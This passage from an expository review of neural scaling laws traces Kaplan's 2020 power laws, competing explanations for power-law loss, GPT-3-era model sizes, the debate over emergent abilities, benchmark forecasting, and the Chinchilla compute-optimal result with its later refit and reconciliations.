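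They had also not tried higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each update, in runs that stopped before convergence. This matters because the allocation rule recommends such runs. If short runs do better with other settings, the experiments would give a wrong estimate of how much higher a model's loss is when training stops early.

The laws also contradict each other at large scale. Under the allocation rule, data grows so slowly that the data law allows loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts C^−0.05. The two predictions meet at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and beyond that point they cannot both be right. Kaplan and colleagues put the uncertainty in these values at about a factor of ten in either direction. They suggested that the crossing might be where a transformer has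 extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the lowest possible loss.

That suggestion is doubtful because the parameter law predicts a loss of 1.60 nats at 175 billion parameters, which is already below the supposed minimum. The crossing also depends on an allocation rule that later work corrected, so the crossing is better read as a sign that the formulas stop holding at some scale than as a measurement of the minimum loss for language.

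None of the three laws includes a loss floor, although the team knew that loss on real text must have one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The 2020 exponents may therefore fit the measured range well but poorly estimate how quickly the loss approaches its floor.

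### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory underlying the formulas. More than six years later, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) described the origins of the power laws as still debated.

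*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls it a leading hypothesis that scaling laws reflect statistical structure in the data. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few words very common and most rare. If other patterns in language are distributed similarly, the mechanism Zhao describes, in which a model learns the most important patterns first, would produce a power law in the loss. Researchers have proved versions of this for linear models and for small networks on artificial tasks. Those settings are very different from a transformer learning to predict text, so the proofs show that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in language models.

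In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted data exponents from measurements of text. Their theory starts from the fact that words further back are usually less useful for predicting the next one. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. In a dataset of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations falls as D^−0.5. A model can learn to use a token at distance n only if the correlation is stronger than the noise, so the useful context length grows as D^(1/(2β)).

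They then measured how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^−γ, where n is the context length. Combining the two relations gives a data exponent of γ/(2β), with neither γ nor β fitted to the curve of loss against data.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
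| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, for example, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

To test the predictions, the team trained small transformers based on GPT-2 and on LLaMA, a later family from Meta. The models' losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The theory also predicted how losses at different context lengths should line up after rescaling, and they largely did. This second match makes a coincidence less likely than a match on two exponents alone would. One of the theory's two inputs, γ, is not fully independent of language models, because the team estimated it from the losses of trained models. But several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

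The main limitation of this evidence is its small scale. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

A different experiment shows that loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network nor the walks contained any power laws, but loss still followed power laws in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. These fitted much better than exponential curves. The researchers then trained models on increasingly simplified versions of real language. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the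 complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

Liu and Gore attribute the exponents to the network and its training. Language models use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. To make one token almost certain, a model must push its scores far apart, and the training signal weakens as it approaches that certainty. By their analysis, the part of the loss due to incomplete training therefore falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3, largely regardless of the text. If each update uses new text, the same exponent applies to data. They attribute other parts of the loss to limited width and limited depth, which combine in a well-proportioned network to give an exponent of 1/3 for parameters too.

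Liu and Gore checked this against published results for three families of language models, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, which makes it the explanation tested on the largest models. The fits are good, but they are weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values, adjusted the other constants to match the data, and left out Chinchilla runs with too little training. They also count two earlier estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3, but a range that wide is also consistent with other theories.

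If the statistics of the text set the exponent, training on different text could make loss fall faster with each increase in data. If softmax sets it, better text can lower the loss curve but not make it steeper. Liu and Gore also infer that the number of updates limits training more than the supply of new text does, so reusing good text could keep lowering the loss.

In small-scale experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues measured different exponents for two kinds of text, and both were well below 1/3. This is evidence against a universal exponent of 1/3, but it does not refute Liu and Gore, whose formula is meant for large, well-trained models. A more decisive test would be to train large models of the same design on texts with different measured values of γ and β, and check whether the data exponent changes as predicted.

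## 2020 to 2022: growth to 540 billion parameters, and what size predicts about abilities

OpenAI used the first scaling laws within months. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. By April 2022 Google had trained a model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Loss kept falling much as the formulas predicted, which raised the harder question of whether developers could also predict what a model would be able to do.

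### GPT-3 and its smaller versions

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test whether the power law held at larger sizes for both loss and practical tasks. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. They also followed the advice to spend compute on size. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute to train as the largest version of RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters.

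GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the rule that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed would have made that ratio even lower. By their fitted constants, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 340 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates. It drew more often on the sources it considered better, so the models went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training, while more than half of the filtered web pages went unused.

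The team added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that the power law relating loss to compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure.

The researchers relied on few-shot prompting to measure abilities. They put solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the context before a new problem and left the parameters unchanged. On CoQA, a test of questions about a document, GPT-2 had scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 predicted 76.2% of final words without examples and 86.4% with them. The examples helped only models large enough to use them, and lowered the smallest model's LAMBADA accuracy by almost 20 points.

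Few-shot scores rose with size on most tasks, but in different ways.

| Parameters | SAT analogies | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 350 million | 40.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 760 million | 42.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 40.6% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 48.4% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.9% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 53.5% | 55.5% | 7.1% |
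| 175 billion | 65.2% | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The analogies come from an American college entrance exam, on which guessing gives 20% and applicants averaged 57%. The models' scores on them rise fairly steadily with size. Addition scores stay close to zero and then jump from 12% to 56% when the model roughly doubles in size. The jump in multiplication is weaker evidence of a sudden gain, because the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, while other neighbouring models in the table differ by a factor of less than 3. A model with 50 billion parameters might have scored in between.

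Memorisation explains little of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

The team also tested whether people can recognise machine-written news, a question from the GPT-2 release. It asked about 80 Americans per model to judge short articles. A program selected the articles so that nobody could pick out the best ones. Participants were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles and 52% of the time about GPT-3's, compared with 50% for guessing.

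### Larger models, similar amounts of text

Other developers soon built dense models of this kind. AI21 Labs made Jurassic-1, and DeepMind described Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly trained Megatron-Turing NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) presented it as the largest dense transformer at the time. Google built LaMDA, a model for conversation, and then PaLM.

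| Model | Date of paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
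| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 1.4 |

The token counts for the four models between GPT-3 and PaLM come from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. PaLM's count is calculated from its training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. LaMDA's count is the least certain, because *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives a compute figure for a 68-billion-parameter version that implies a different count, about 320 billion tokens.

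From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, the number of parameters tripled while the number of training tokens stayed near 300 billion. PaLM used far more text, but still fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. More text was available. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens, of which the model could have processed only a small part. Developers used their compute to train larger models until the Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that a model a quarter the size of Gopher could beat it with similar compute.

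### Abilities that appear above a threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected results similar to the addition column above. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The score stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above that level.

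One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. The benefit of a technique can also emerge with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, improved results on mathematical word problems only above about 10²³ FLOP.

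GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be the model's design or its training objective, and suggested a network that also uses the text after a word. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. The flat scores as GPT-3's size increased had misled experts who knew the model well.

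These thresholds depend on the model as well as the ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA were near random, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM was not. That PaLM was smaller than either and was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3, so better data or details of its design must have made the difference. Parameter count is also not the best scale for these thresholds, since Gopher and the much smaller Chinchilla passed the one for MMLU at about the same compute. It is hard to separate the effects of parameters and compute in the other models of the period, because they were trained on nearly the same number of tokens and so compute rose in step with parameters.

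### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, so a model's accuracy on each token can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

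Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum, one token per digit, and its loss on each digit halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. At a loss of L, the model gives the correct digit a probability of e^−L, so if errors on different digits are independent, it gets all five right with a probability of e^−5L.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit correct | Average correct digits out of five | Whole answer correct |
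|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The loss follows an exact power law, and the model doesn't change suddenly at any size. But someone who tested the two smallest models on 100 sums would see scores of about zero and might conclude that the models could not add. The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the answer. A model would need 100 times as many parameters to reach the same score on 20-digit sums.

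Real models behave at least partly like this. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and his co-authors changed the metric for addition problems, the models got more digits right as they grew, without a sudden jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

The original paper had anticipated much of this. It warned that exact-match scores can disguise gradual improvement, and it measured the loss on six of its BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss improved even among small models that scored close to random. However, scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and errors cannot compound over a long answer. The loss measurements also could not be used to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

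Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. If the correct sum is 7,997, the answer 1,997 has three of its four digits right but is useless, as is a program that fails to run because of one wrong character. All-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice, so a sharp rise in them can have real consequences even if the model improved gradually.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

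The choice of metric does not explain every jump, because some remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test of this on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using models saved at intermediate points in training. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, a measure Schaeffer and colleagues had also used, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve.

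This finding makes such abilities partly predictable. A developer who knows the critical loss can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. But someone must first find the critical loss by training a model whose loss falls below it.

Chance can produce jumps too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters, among other things. The researchers tested addition on numbers longer than those in training, and the results fell into two separate clusters. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, they also used a measure that changes continuously with the model's predictions, the largest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test. The results still clustered. Developers usually train only one model per size because large models are expensive. If results at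 a given size fall into two clusters, the point where a chart of these single runs shows a jump can depend on the seeds.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. Sharp transitions also appear in losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. Researchers still cannot tell in general which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

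Schaeffer and colleagues therefore showed that a sharp rise in a score is not by itself evidence of a sudden change in the model, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. Finding a smooth underlying quantity afterwards is of limited help in forecasting, because the forecaster has to choose that quantity beforehand and know how it translates into the score.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

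OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-4, whose size it did not disclose. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a practical reason: a training run that large is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company needed methods that behave predictably as models grow. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to the final losses of smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss floor that the laws of 2020 left out. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and tested it on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

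OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded by running the model's code. It had models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute attempt the problems many times, and took the logarithm of the share of attempts that passed. The average of this logarithm over a set of problems approached zero roughly as a power of compute. Taking the logarithm helps for the same reason as in the five-digit example, where e^−5L jumps but its logarithm, −5L, changes smoothly.

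OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Before training ended, it registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on each group. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but the method works only if the smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It cannot be used for tasks on which every smaller model always fails, where a warning would be most valuable. Outsiders also cannot repeat the prediction, since OpenAI did not publish the training compute or the details of the smaller models.

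### Predicting benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers outside the largest companies have tried to make such predictions routine. They usually predict the loss, or the probability of the correct answer, from compute, and then convert that into accuracy. The conversion is plausible because, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes, models with the same loss tend to get the same scores even if they differ in parameters and training tokens. In the best case, a suitable transformation makes the relation between loss and scores a straight line, but this does not always work, and researchers have not agreed on a standard method.

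Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models give to wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 35% gets the point if the other three have 25%, 20% and 20%, but loses it if one of them has 45%. Predicting the score therefore requires a forecast of how probability is spread across the wrong options as well as the probability of the correct one.

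*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes skipping the intermediate step and fitting accuracy directly to training compute, with an extension for different ratios of tokens to parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) abandons fixed formulas because some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse. It instead trains a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The method needs the early part of the curve, so it is more useful for monitoring a run in progress than for deciding whether to start one.

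Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a question closer to a planner's: for a given amount of training compute, how high a score can a developer reach after the usual further training on instructions and tasks? They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. Instead of an average, they fitted a curve with about 98% of models below it, which represents what good practice achieves while ignoring a few outliers. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises with compute and then levels off:

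score = y₀ + H × σ(a + β log₁₀ C), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here y₀ is the lowest score, H is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The table gives the fitted scores for 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly |
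| BBH | Difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, scores rose |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relation lasts by dividing models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting the curve to one period and checking it on the next. If the curve still held, about 2% of the newer models would lie above it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, too many newer models lay above the curve, because developers had learned to get better results from the same compute.

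The further training makes the largest difference on mathematics and instruction-following, the same two benchmarks where the curve moved. Models that have only learned to predict text fall well short of the attainable level on both, but they already score close to it on MMLU-Pro. Among such models, larger ones quite often score lower than smaller ones. Compute therefore predicts the score a model can eventually reach better than it predicts the score straight after the first stage of training.

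The sigmoid is only modestly more accurate than a single fixed score per benchmark, which ignores compute. The sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, and the fixed score missed it by 3.6. The checks also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached. They show that on many tasks a developer can estimate the scores of upcoming models of a familiar size, but they do not test forecasts for a model larger than any before it, the kind of forecast Brown and colleagues needed when GPT-3 failed at Word in Context.

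## 2022: the Chinchilla result and its later checks

In March 2022, a month before Google described PaLM, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which gave evidence that the largest language models had far too many parameters for the compute spent on them. The paper revisited how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put most of any increase in compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and they trained Chinchilla to test this against DeepMind's Gopher.

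### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained more than 400 dense models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in its analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 analysis had fewer than 100 million.

Hoffmann and colleagues also matched the decline in the learning rate to the length of each training run. Models usually end with a lower loss if this rate falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned one long decline, over about 130 billion tokens, for every model, and had read off the loss at earlier points. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that the rate has barely begun to fall when a model is stopped after 10 billion tokens of such a run, so its loss is higher than it would be in a run planned for 10 billion tokens. In their tests, planning the decline for over 25% more tokens than the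 run used clearly raised the loss.

They then estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. One used the lower envelope of many training curves. For each model size up to about 10 billion parameters, they did four runs, the longest planned for 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute used. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the curve with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the number of tokens it had processed. Power laws fitted to these points gave an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

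Another estimate compared models trained with equal compute. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each, and gave every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. Very small models had too few parameters and very large ones had too few tokens, so the final loss was lowest at a size in between. The researchers fitted a parabola to the plot of loss against size for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the matching token count as compute to the power 0.51. Repeating the method on two other datasets gave model-size exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

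The remaining estimate came from a formula fitted to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor. The parameter term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the token term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The best split follows from the formula. Since compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget C fixes the product of N and D, and 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the parameter term by α% and raises the token term by β%. At the best split the gain and the cost are equal:

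α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

best N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

best D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an α of about 0.339 and a β of about 0.285, which gives exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | With ten times the compute |
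|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Curves of equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |

On these estimates, the large models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on too little text. According to the training-curve estimate, 175 billion parameters would be the best size only with 3.7 trillion training tokens and about 12 times GPT-3's compute. A trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and more than 220 times Gopher's compute.

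### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's compute, the estimates put the best size between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two runs as using equal compute, but the formula 6ND gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, about 17% more than the 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher.

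| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench, 62 of its tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions, with five examples | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| LAMBADA, final word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It also narrowly beat Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA, though it had less than a seventh as many parameters.

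This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but the two models differ in more than size and amount of training data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of texts. The new optimiser lowered the loss in DeepMind's tests on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model with all these changes, so it is unclear how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU they explain.

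Because Chinchilla was trained on more data, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to text-prediction tests and more to MMLU and BIG-Bench, where they considered leakage less of a concern. They also acknowledged having only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate sizes.

### The error in the fitted formula

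The small differences between the three exponents matter over a long extrapolation. The table shows the recommended number of training tokens for a model of a given size under each estimate.

| Parameters | Envelope of training curves | Curves of equal compute | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
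| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula favoured smaller models. They attributed this to a slight curve in the data that the formula weighted more heavily. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI found a simpler cause. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a published chart, using each point's position to get the model's size and compute, and its colour to get the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

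| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Parameter exponent β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two estimates. The disagreement therefore came from the constants rather than the formula.

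Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a suspiciously narrow 80% interval for the parameter exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was roughly 50 times as wide.

One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The program that searched for the best constants minimised the average error over all runs, when it should have used the sum. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The team had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs. Those refits also stopped early, and the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the results looked far more consistent than they were.

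Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who used the printed constants got a poor fit even to DeepMind's own runs.

### Where Chinchilla's lower loss comes from

The refitted formula shows how the new split lowers the loss.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
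| Parameters N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Parameter term, 482.01/N^0.3478 | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Token term, 2,085.43/D^0.3658 | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss in nats per token | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which makes its parameter term 62% larger, but it has almost five times as many tokens, which cuts the token term by 43%. Because Gopher's token term was much larger than its parameter term, the total falls from about 2.00 to 1.97 nats. Roughly a quarter of that fall comes from Chinchilla's slightly larger compute.

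At the best split, adding 1% to the tokens lowers the loss as much as adding 1% to the parameters. For Gopher, adding tokens would have lowered the loss almost three times as much, while for Chinchilla the two effects are nearly equal. With Chinchilla's compute, the refitted formula gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose.

The predicted gain of 0.026 nats is 14% of Gopher's predicted loss above the floor, though it seems small next to the 7.6-point improvement on MMLU. The measured gap was probably wider than the formula predicts. On ordinary web pages, Chinchilla averaged 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher 0.691, a difference of about 0.07 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. This comparison is rough because the texts differ from those used to fit the formula, but it suggests that the new optimiser and other changes also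 helped.

### Why the 2020 rule was different

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the optimal number of parameters grows with compute to the power of 0.73, while the Chinchilla team (Hoffmann and colleagues) found an exponent of about 0.50. The Chinchilla team attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. In 2024, two other research groups tried to explain the difference, and both concluded that the schedule has little effect on the exponent.

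Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to the 2020 parameter counts, which left out embeddings. They estimated that a model with about 10 million parameters in its layers has about another 10 million in its embeddings. When embeddings make up most of a small model's parameters, doubling the total far more than doubles the number in the layers. So if the best total size grows as C^0.5, the best size without embeddings appears to grow much faster.

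To test this, they used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, removed embeddings from the parameter and compute counts, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the published 0.73. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without them.

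The other group retraced the 2020 experiments with more than 900 training runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two web datasets. Kaplan and colleagues had first measured an exponent of 0.88 with a fixed batch size, then adjusted it to the better-known 0.73 by estimating how much compute smaller batches would save. Porian and colleagues started from the 0.88 result. They copied the main settings, got close to that number, and then changed one thing at a time.

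| Setting | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Settings close to those of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting it understates the compute by about 10% for the largest models in these experiments and about 90% for the smallest.

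The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was too long for small models, which often reached their best stopping point before the warm-up ended. This made the best number of tokens for small compute budgets look larger than it was, so that number appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to as many tokens as the model has parameters.

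The last correction was to the batch size. With about 524,000 tokens per update, the small models finished training after only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.50, even though the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law predicts a best model size within 15% of the actual one. A falling learning rate still gives a lower loss at a given budget, but it doesn't much change the best split of compute between model size and training data.

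The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues' models apparently used one table as both the input embeddings and the output layer, so leaving it out of the parameter count also left out its compute. The groups disagree on whether this explains nearly all of the discrepancy. Pearce and Song tried to reproduce the adjusted figure of 0.73 and found that counting alone could account for it. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88 and needed the warm-up and the tuning as well to explain it.

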